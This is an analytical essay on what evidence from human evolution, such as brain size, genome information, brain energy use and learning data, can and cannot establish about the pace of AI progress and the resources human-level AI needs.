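In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky argues that our ancestors must have needed more than larger brains to become human. Selection can change an organ's size quickly, so he thinks humans would have evolved much sooner if tripling or quadrupling an early ancestor's brain had been enough. The guppy experiments support his point about speed. An ape's brain growing at a hundredth of the rate of the guppies' brains would triple in about 7,300 generations, or less than 200,000 years. However, our ancestors' brains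 may have grown slowly only because they could not get enough food to support larger ones.

There is also more direct evidence that the brain changed in other ways. The human-specific gene SRGAP2C makes synapses, the connections between neurons, mature more slowly and increases the density of synapses. Slower development may give children more time to learn from other people. The arcuate fasciculus, a bundle of nerve fibres that connects regions people use for language, is larger in humans than in chimpanzees and reaches further into the side of the brain.

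Language is the most obvious difference between apes and humans. Richard Ngo, in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, notes that no other animal has even a simple form of it, though parrots can pronounce words. Children learn to speak with little teaching. They may have inherited abilities specifically for language, or they may use more general abilities that apes have in a weaker form. If language needed many specialised changes, the step from ape to human was larger than the similarity between their brains suggests.

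### Yudkowsky's argument from human evolution

Yudkowsky thinks our evolution is evidence that small improvements in how a mind works can bring large gains in ability. He uses it to support the possibility of an intelligence explosion, in which an AI improves its own design, uses its greater ability to improve the design again, and soon far surpasses people. His argument from brain size goes roughly as follows:

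1. An animal can spend energy on its brain or on something else, such as its immune system. Selection should shift energy towards whichever would add more offspring, until a little extra energy is worth about the same in either place.
2. Suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same work with 19% of the body's energy instead of 20%. If extra thinking were worth little, the brain should shrink and the animal should spend the savings elsewhere.
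3. Our ancestors' brains became better organised, but they also grew. Better organisation must therefore have made additional brain tissue more valuable.

The last step of the argument assumes that brains grew because more thinking was useful. González-Forero's model, in which the human brain is a by-product of selection on another trait, is a reason to doubt this.

Yudkowsky also looks for signs that intelligence became harder to improve as it increased. If it had, progress should have slowed as our ancestors approached the human level. He sees no slowdown in the fossils and tools, and brain size seems to have grown at a steady or slightly increasing rate. Selection for intelligence may have strengthened over the same period, which could hide a slowdown. But he points out that even strong selection takes time when one change is useful only after another has spread. A mutation that increases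 offspring by 3% needs about 875 generations to spread through a population of 500,000.

Six million years is 240,000 generations of 25 years, enough for about 270 such mutations to spread one after another. Many more could have spread at the same time if they didn't depend on each other, and a mutation can become useful before the previous one has spread to everyone. Still, this leaves little time to build a complicated new organ from nothing, which may be why a human brain looks so much like an enlarged chimpanzee brain.

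Yudkowsky applies this to machines by imagining that engineers take 80 years to build an AI equal to *Homo erectus*, an extinct human relative with a brain about two-thirds the size of ours. He would be astonished if they then needed another 90 years to match *Homo sapiens*, because evolution took far longer to get to *Homo erectus* than to get from there to us. He compares human intelligence to icing on a cake that chimpanzees already have, and reasons that someone who can bake the cake should not have much trouble with the icing.

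He allows one exception. The remaining step to human-level AI could be long if engineers match the performance of *Homo erectus* on most tasks without building anything that works like its brain, much as chess programs beat people without thinking like them. AI has developed more like this exception than like his main case. GPT-6 Astra solved research-level mathematics problems while leading models still had trouble with some tasks that rats can do, so these machines have much of what evolved late in humans without all of the older abilities beneath it. Since they never went through an ape stage, nobody can say how far past it they are.

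### What selection was favouring

Christiano explained the sudden jump differently in a 2018 essay, which Ngo quotes at length. Chimpanzees did not evolve to invent technology, do science or build up a culture, so simple changes might make them much better at all three. Selection did not favor such changes until they helped individuals reproduce, and then those abilities could improve very fast. AI developers, by contrast, try to make their systems more useful at every stage, so Christiano expects usefulness to increase more smoothly.

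A commenter on *Continuing the takeoffs debate* compares this to a physicist who takes up abstract algebra after years of studying physics and learns it quickly because physics already requires a lot of mathematics. The physicist's skill in algebra would jump suddenly, but someone who had studied algebra from the start would have improved more gradually.

Ngo finds this plausible but far from fully convincing. He explains how culture might have advanced suddenly even if selection had favoured it all along. If each generation has a 90% chance of copying a skill correctly, the skill lasts about 10 generations on average, and at 95% it lasts about 20. A small improvement in copying can greatly increase how much a culture accumulates. One of his readers replied that some skills are easier to copy than others, so the number of skills a group can pass on might still grow gradually.

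Ngo also doubts that AI developers will always pursue the changes that matter most. Researchers neglected neural networks for years after a critical book by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, and developers may be unable to measure some of the abilities they want. A neglected idea could then bring a sudden improvement when somebody tries it. This would be a reason to expect jumps, but it is based on how researchers work and doesn't depend on the step from ape to human.

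Christiano's reply is a strong argument against the claim that progress in AI must be sudden because human evolution was. It doesn't contradict the biological claim and even depends on something similar, since he too thinks simple changes to chimpanzees could have had large effects. He and Yudkowsky disagree mainly about whether engineers would find such changes suddenly or would already be making steady progress towards the same abilities.

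### Culture and the speed of learning

*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) attributes the jump from ape to human to culture. Most of what an animal learns is lost when it dies, while its genes pass to the next generation. Once people could pass on much of what they had learned, knowledge could build up far faster than genetic changes.

Pope estimates the difference by assuming that a brain makes two small adjustments per second, or about 1.2 billion over a 20-year generation. Even if only one in 10,000 adds anything lasting to culture, culture advances roughly 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution.

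The exact figure means little because it equates one adjustment to a brain with one generation of selection. In Hledík and colleagues' example, selection could add as many as 600 bits of information per generation. If each lasting adjustment added one bit, culture would be only about 200 times as fast as selection. That would still be a large jump, and it could have happened without any sudden improvement in individual brains.

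Pope argues that no similar gain is available to AI developers. They use most of their computation to train one large model, and they do not discard what it has learned each time they make a small change to its design. They usually train the next model from scratch, but it uses much more computation than the last. If it uses ten times as much, reusing all the computation that went into the previous model would save only 10%. Language models also learn from human writing, so they benefit from accumulated culture from the start.

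Accumulated culture explains why human technology could advance so much in the past 10,000 years while brains did not grow. It explains less well how our ancestors became able to accumulate culture. Yudkowsky suspects that even if chimpanzees could transfer skills directly from one brain to another, they would never understand linear algebra. Culture and better brains probably both mattered, and each may have made the other more useful.

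Pope thinks AI could progress very fast if AI systems did much of the research on their successors, or gathered their own training data much faster than scientists can. We can study both possibilities directly in AI systems, and the history of apes is not evidence for either.

### At most one very lucky step

Luck might also make the speed of human evolution misleading. Suppose our evolution included four hard steps, or very improbable transitions, and the last one produced human-level intelligence. The chance that any of the other three also happened in the past six million years is about 0.4%, so Shulman and Bostrom allow at most one hard step in that time.

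Yudkowsky doubts that there was even one hard step, because the time from *Australopithecus*, an early ancestor or close relative of ours, to *Homo sapiens* is too short. The strength of this argument depends on when the wait for the step began. If only an australopithecine could have taken the step, the wait lasted about four million years. With four hard steps, only about 0.3% of successful planets would complete the last one so quickly. If any monkey or ape could have taken it, the wait began about 40 million years ago, and the figure is about 3%. If elephants, crows and many other animals could have taken it too, the wait may have been much longer, and the timing would hardly be surprising.

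A single lucky step is therefore most plausible if many kinds of animal could have taken it but did not. That step might still be easy for engineers. If it was crossing the barrier to imitation that Boyd and Richerson describe, engineers can avoid the problem by giving machines human knowledge. But if it was finding an unlikely arrangement of neurons, engineers might have to find that arrangement or something equally good.

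### How much new design the step needed

These objections weaken the biological claim less than the engineering claim. Even at 600 bits per generation, selection could have added at most about 144 million bits, or 18 megabytes, in 240,000 generations. That is about the size of a few photographs, and it includes every trait that changed, such as upright walking and disease resistance. At Kimura's much lower rate of 0.29 bits per generation, the total would be about 9 kilobytes. These figures depend on the assumptions behind each rate, but both suggest that the genetic instructions for turning an ape into a human were short.

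The step from ape to human was short because it changed an animal that already worked. Similarly, a software update can be tiny even when the program it modifies is enormous, but it is useless without that program. Engineers don't have an ape's brain to modify, so they can't infer from the size of the step how much they still have to build.

Short instructions can also be hard to find. A random 80-bit password takes only 10 bytes, but guessing it could take about 10<sup>24</sup> attempts. The differences between apes and humans probably did not have to arise all at once, because many of the changes could have been useful separately. But if one of those changes was a hard step, its small size would not have made it easy to find.

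We also can't convert the six million years into a forecast. People have worked on AI for about 70 years, and 1% of that is about eight months. Predicting from this that machines will go from ape level to human level in eight months would repeat the mistake of the 1903 editorial on flying machines, which assumed that engineering time grows in proportion to evolutionary time.

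## What can evolutionary evidence still bound?

Evolution has produced a working example of human-level intelligence, the human brain, so whatever the brain uses must be enough to produce that level of intelligence. But nobody can use the six million years between apes and humans to make a forecast.

### What one example can prove

An upper bound on a requirement is an amount known to be enough, and a lower bound is an amount below which nothing will work. Suppose a family moves house in six trips with a small van. Six is then an upper bound on the number of trips they needed, though someone better at packing might have managed with fewer. A lower bound has to hold for every way of packing. If the family owns 35 crates and the van holds at most ten, they need at least four trips however they pack.

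A working example gives only an upper bound on the resources needed, because an untried method might need fewer. An example that needs fewer resources can lower that bound, but no number of examples can establish a minimum.

A lower bound on what intelligence needs would have to come from a limit that applies to every possible design. Landauer's minimum energy for erasing a bit is one such limit. But nobody knows how many bits a thinker has to erase, so we can't use it to calculate a minimum energy for human-level thought.

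### Brains as proof of possibility

The most secure bound is that human-level intelligence is possible. If physical processes in the brain produce our intelligence, then matter in the right arrangement can be intelligent, however unlikely that arrangement was to evolve. This would be true even if only one living planet in 10<sup>1000</sup> ever produced a brain like ours, so the bias from our own existence doesn't affect the conclusion.

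The weak point of this example is that the brain is living tissue, while AI developers use digital chips. In Yudkowsky's (2021) *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, an imaginary dialogue about forecasting, one character objects that the brain is our only example, and that perhaps a computer could match it only by simulating all its neurotransmitters, the chemicals that carry signals between neurons. Yudkowsky finds this far-fetched. Even if it were true, it would change how much computation AI needs rather than whether AI is possible, provided that a computer can in principle simulate the chemistry. Someone who denies that, or who thinks the mind is not wholly physical, will not accept the example, and evolutionary history can't settle that dispute.

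### Power

An adult brain needs about 400 kilocalories a day, or 20 watts, according to *The Natural Science Underlying Big History*. Over 30 years that is about 5,300 kilowatt-hours, roughly what an average American home uses in six months. That is enough energy for a brain to reach the human-level intelligence of a 30-year-old, including all the learning and thinking it does along the way.

Training a leading AI model takes far more energy. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 310 million kilowatt-hours to train Grok 4, which it released in July 2025. Epoch AI started with 246 million hours of work by Nvidia H100 chips, which draw up to 700 watts each, then added the power for cooling and other equipment and allowed for the chips running below their maximum. That much energy would power about 59,000 brains for 30 years. Epoch AI warns that it relied on vague public statements by xAI. Later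 models may have needed more, since Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that, as of 2025, the power needed to train leading models was doubling every year.

The brain doesn't use 20 watts throughout life. *Energetic Constraints Produce Self-sustained Oscillatory Dynamics in Neuronal Networks* gives about 120 kilocalories a day for a newborn's brain, or about 6 watts, while a young child's brain may use more than an adult's. These differences are tiny compared with a factor of 59,000. Including the body, which the brain needs in order to work, makes a bigger difference. Counting the whole body's 100 watts would reduce the factor to about 12,000. *The restless brain* reports that a mental task often adds less than 5% to the energy the brain was already using, so we can't make the brain look more efficient by counting only the hours a person spends thinking hard.

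The comparison also favors the human learner because developers can copy a trained model and let millions of people use it, whereas each new person has to learn from the beginning. And the 5,300 kilowatt-hours leave out the energy that went into evolving the brain. The bound therefore shows that physics allows a much more efficient learner than Grok 4, but not that anyone can build one from silicon.

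### Inherited information

The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs, or letters of DNA. At two bits per pair, it holds at most 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes. *Lost in translation* compares this to the contents of an old compact disc, and notes that the total assumes every position is functional, which is implausible. Biologists disagree about how much of our DNA does anything. If a tenth of it does, the figure falls to about 78 megabytes, and many of those instructions are for parts of the body other than the brain, such as bones and livers.

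Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, calls the small size of the genome compared with the brain it produces a "genomic bottleneck". The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses, so its genome could list every connection. A human brain has about 10<sup>11</sup> neurons, and Zador allows 1,000 synapses for each:

1. Choosing one target out of 10<sup>11</sup> neurons takes log₂(10<sup>11</sup>), or about 37 bits.
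2. With 10<sup>14</sup> synapses, a complete list of targets takes 3.7 × 10<sup>15</sup> bits.
3. That is about 600,000 times as much as the genome can hold.

The genome must therefore contain rules for wiring a brain rather than a list of connections. A rule as short as "connect to your four nearest neighbours" could wire a grid of any size, though that grid would not be very intelligent.

Zador and his colleagues later tested whether short rules could also produce a network with useful abilities (Shuvaev, Lachi et al., 2024, *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*). They used one small neural network as a "genome" that set the strength of all of the roughly 600,000 connections in a larger network for recognising handwritten digits. A genome 322 times smaller than the larger network produced one that classified 94% of digits correctly before any training of its own, compared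 with 10% for a random network and 98% for a fully trained one. With a genome about 1,000 times smaller, accuracy was still 79%.

Zador had also suggested that a bottleneck might be an advantage, because a short code has no room for details and has to capture general patterns. The experiments gave this only mixed support. The compressed networks started with a higher score but did not learn faster. A genome from the digit task slightly slowed learning on a new task, recognising clothes, though in another experiment, part of a network compressed on photographs helped with reading house numbers. These results show that compression can preserve an ability, but the networks were small and the tasks simple, so they don't show that 775 megabytes of any kind would be enough for a mind.

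The AI counterpart to this figure is the size of the program that trains a network, not the size of the trained network. An adult's brain also contains a lifetime of learning, and may hold far more than 775 megabytes.

### Does the genome contain the instructions?

DNA does nothing by itself. Proteins in the fertilised egg read it, and the growing embryo depends on how proteins fold and how cells stick together. *The Genomic Code* (Mitchell and Cheney, 2024) discusses a comparison between the genome and a recipe, which can leave out the chemistry of baking because the oven and the ingredients supply it. Some biologists go further and treat the genome as one of several inherited resources, along with the cell, its surroundings and, in some species, culture. If they are right, the human genome's 775 megabytes leave out much of what makes a person.

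Mitchell and Cheney have a partial answer. The egg passes on proteins and chemical marks on its DNA, but the genomes of the previous generation directed the making of both, so most of that information is not an extra inheritance on top of DNA. *Constructive connectomics* similarly holds that the capacity of the fertilised egg largely limits the information available for wiring a brain. But this answer doesn't cover the laws of physics, the womb or the people who bring up the child. How genetic information and outside influences combine to make an organism is a central unsolved problem, according to Jost (2020) in *Biological information*.

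The information missing from the genome hardly matters when we compare species. Mouse eggs and human eggs obey the same physics and contain much the same machinery, so most of what makes a human brain different from a mouse brain must be in the DNA. But the genome's 775 megabytes is a poor bound on how long a computer program for intelligence would have to be, because an embryo uses its genome through chemistry that would take a great deal of code to simulate. Engineers may not need most of that chemistry, since they don't have to grow a brain from a cell, but they can't learn from the genome how much they can leave out.

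### Experience

A 30-year-old has lived for about 950 million seconds and slept through roughly a third of them. A billion seconds of experience is therefore enough to reach human-level intelligence, at least for a learner that starts with a human brain.

We can set a generous upper limit on how much language a person takes in without knowing how much people hear and read. Someone who listened to speech at 150 words a minute for 16 hours a day would hear about 1.6 billion words in 30 years. Our World in Data reports that the largest AI training sets contain trillions of data points. For language models, these are tokens, pieces of text that average about three-quarters of an English word. A trillion tokens is therefore about 750 billion words, more than 450 times the upper limit for a person. Some of the difference arises because a language model learns about more subjects and more languages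 than any person does. But people clearly can learn to speak and reason from far fewer words than developers now use to train models.

People learn from words, but also by looking at things, picking them up and asking questions about them. The eyes alone send the brain far more data than a conversation does. But people who have been blind from birth also learn to speak, reason and do mathematics, so visual data can't be necessary for these abilities. Their example lowers the upper bound on how much data is needed to learn them.

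A more serious weakness is that no child starts from nothing. Zador points out that a colt can walk within hours and a spider can hunt from birth. He also describes two species of deer mice that dig burrows of different shapes. Young raised by the other species still dig like their biological parents. In his view, much of an animal's ability comes from evolution rather than its own learning, and selection could build it in only because quadrillions of animals lived and died over hundreds of millions of years.

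A new neural network usually starts with random weights, as Mitchell and Cheney note, so its training has to make up for lacking the inheritance that every animal receives. We therefore can't use the bound on experience without the bound on inheritance. Together they mean that a learner with no more than 775 megabytes of DNA, a cell to read it and a billion seconds among other people can reach human-level intelligence.

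### Why a short solution can still be hard to find

Each of these bounds describes something that exists, but people may be unable to find it. Instructions for building a mind could be short and still, like a random password, take an enormous number of guesses to discover. One of Zador's examples of a short rule for wiring a network is "find the network that plays Go as well as possible", but somebody still has to do the search. Shuvaev and colleagues produced their compact genomes through long training rather than writing them directly. They trained the large network for a while, fitted the small one to its connections, rebuilt the large network from the small one, and repeated the process many times.

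Unlike someone guessing a password, engineers can study the solution. Scientists published a nearly complete human genome in 2003, but nobody can tell from it how a brain learns, because most genes affect the brain only indirectly and in combination with many others. Researchers can also study brains themselves. Zador notes that convolutional networks, which greatly improved computer vision, took part of their design from the visual cortex. Having a working example must make the search easier, but we don't know by how much.

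### Claims that evolution cannot support

Evolutionary evidence can't establish any of these claims by itself:

- Human-level AI must take at least a certain time to build. The time evolution took depended on how long animals take to breed and on how often selection favoured intelligence.
- It must take at least a certain amount of computation. At best, the evolution anchor shows how much would be enough.
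- It must take a certain amount of insight. Selection had none, so insight isn't strictly necessary for someone who can afford enough trials. How much engineers need with the trials they can afford is a separate question, and a limit on the number of hard steps doesn't answer it.
- It will arrive around a certain date.
- Machines can't become much more intelligent than people. The fastest land animals run at about 100 kilometres an hour, which is no limit for a car.

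The computation that a single brain performs isn't a minimum either. Yudkowsky gives a good reason to think that a well-designed machine could need less. Most neurons can fire at most about 200 times a second, so a brain can complete only about 100 steps in sequence in the time it takes to recognise a face. It compensates by doing an enormous number of things at once. A chip can take billions of steps in sequence. It can imitate many slow units by doing their work in turn, but the reverse isn't always possible, because some steps need the result of the one before. Some tasks that take a brain a huge number of operations may therefore take a chip far fewer. This argument doesn't provide an estimate of the true minimum or a method for reaching it.

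Zador argues that only a machine with a structure like a brain's could match us, which is a claim about the minimum amount of insight needed. He reasons that human abilities are a specialised set, and that an aeroplane, though fast, can't dive into water to catch a fish. But the brain shows only that a brain-like structure is enough. When Zador wrote, neural networks were far behind a four-year-old in language and reasoning. Language models have since solved research-level problems in mathematics with designs that copy little of the brain's wiring. He may still be right about the physical skills of a mouse or a spider, but he would need evidence that other designs fail.

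Dates for human-level AI are even harder to support. Yudkowsky says its arrival depends on how much computing power people have, how much they know about building intelligent systems, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Moravec's 1988 forecast used a trend for the computing power available and an estimate of the brain's computing power for the amount needed. He expected human-level AI by about 2010, when supercomputers would perform ten trillion operations a second. Japan's Earth Simulator passed that speed in 2002, but human-level AI had not arrived by 2010.

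The dates from Cotra's approach have since moved earlier because of newer figures for computing and algorithms, not new evidence about the brain or its evolution.

### How to repair one of these claims

Suppose someone argues that human-level AI must be a long way off because people learn from fewer than two billion words while machines need trillions. This argument assumes that human-level AI must learn from as little data as a person does. To repair it as Kokotajlo proposed in his analysis of flight, we would have to show separately that AI needs to learn from few examples and that engineers will not soon find out how.

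One reason AI might need this ability is that a slow learner's skills might be out of date by the time it had enough experience of running a company. But to show that it does, we would also have to rule out substitutes. A thousand copies of a model could each work for a year and combine what they had learned, or a model could practise in a simulation.

Whether engineers will soon build a machine that learns from as few examples as people do depends partly on how quickly the number of examples needed falls as networks grow, which researchers can measure. Suppose machines now need 1,000 times as many examples as people, and each tenfold increase in network size halves that number. Matching people would take about ten halvings, so the network would have to be ten billion times as large. If each tenfold increase instead cut the number to a tenth, a network 1,000 times as large would be enough.

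Engineers might also discover a better learning method. Kokotajlo doubts this because learning from few examples doesn't seem to require a large brain, so researchers could have discovered how to do it with the small networks they have had for decades. If they failed for that long, more computing power may not help. Mery and Kawecki's fruit flies learned quickly with very small brains. But flies learn only a few kinds of things, and a method that works for them might not work for running a company.

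The repaired argument would depend on evidence about jobs, networks and research, so it would be just as strong if human-level intelligence had evolved a dozen times.
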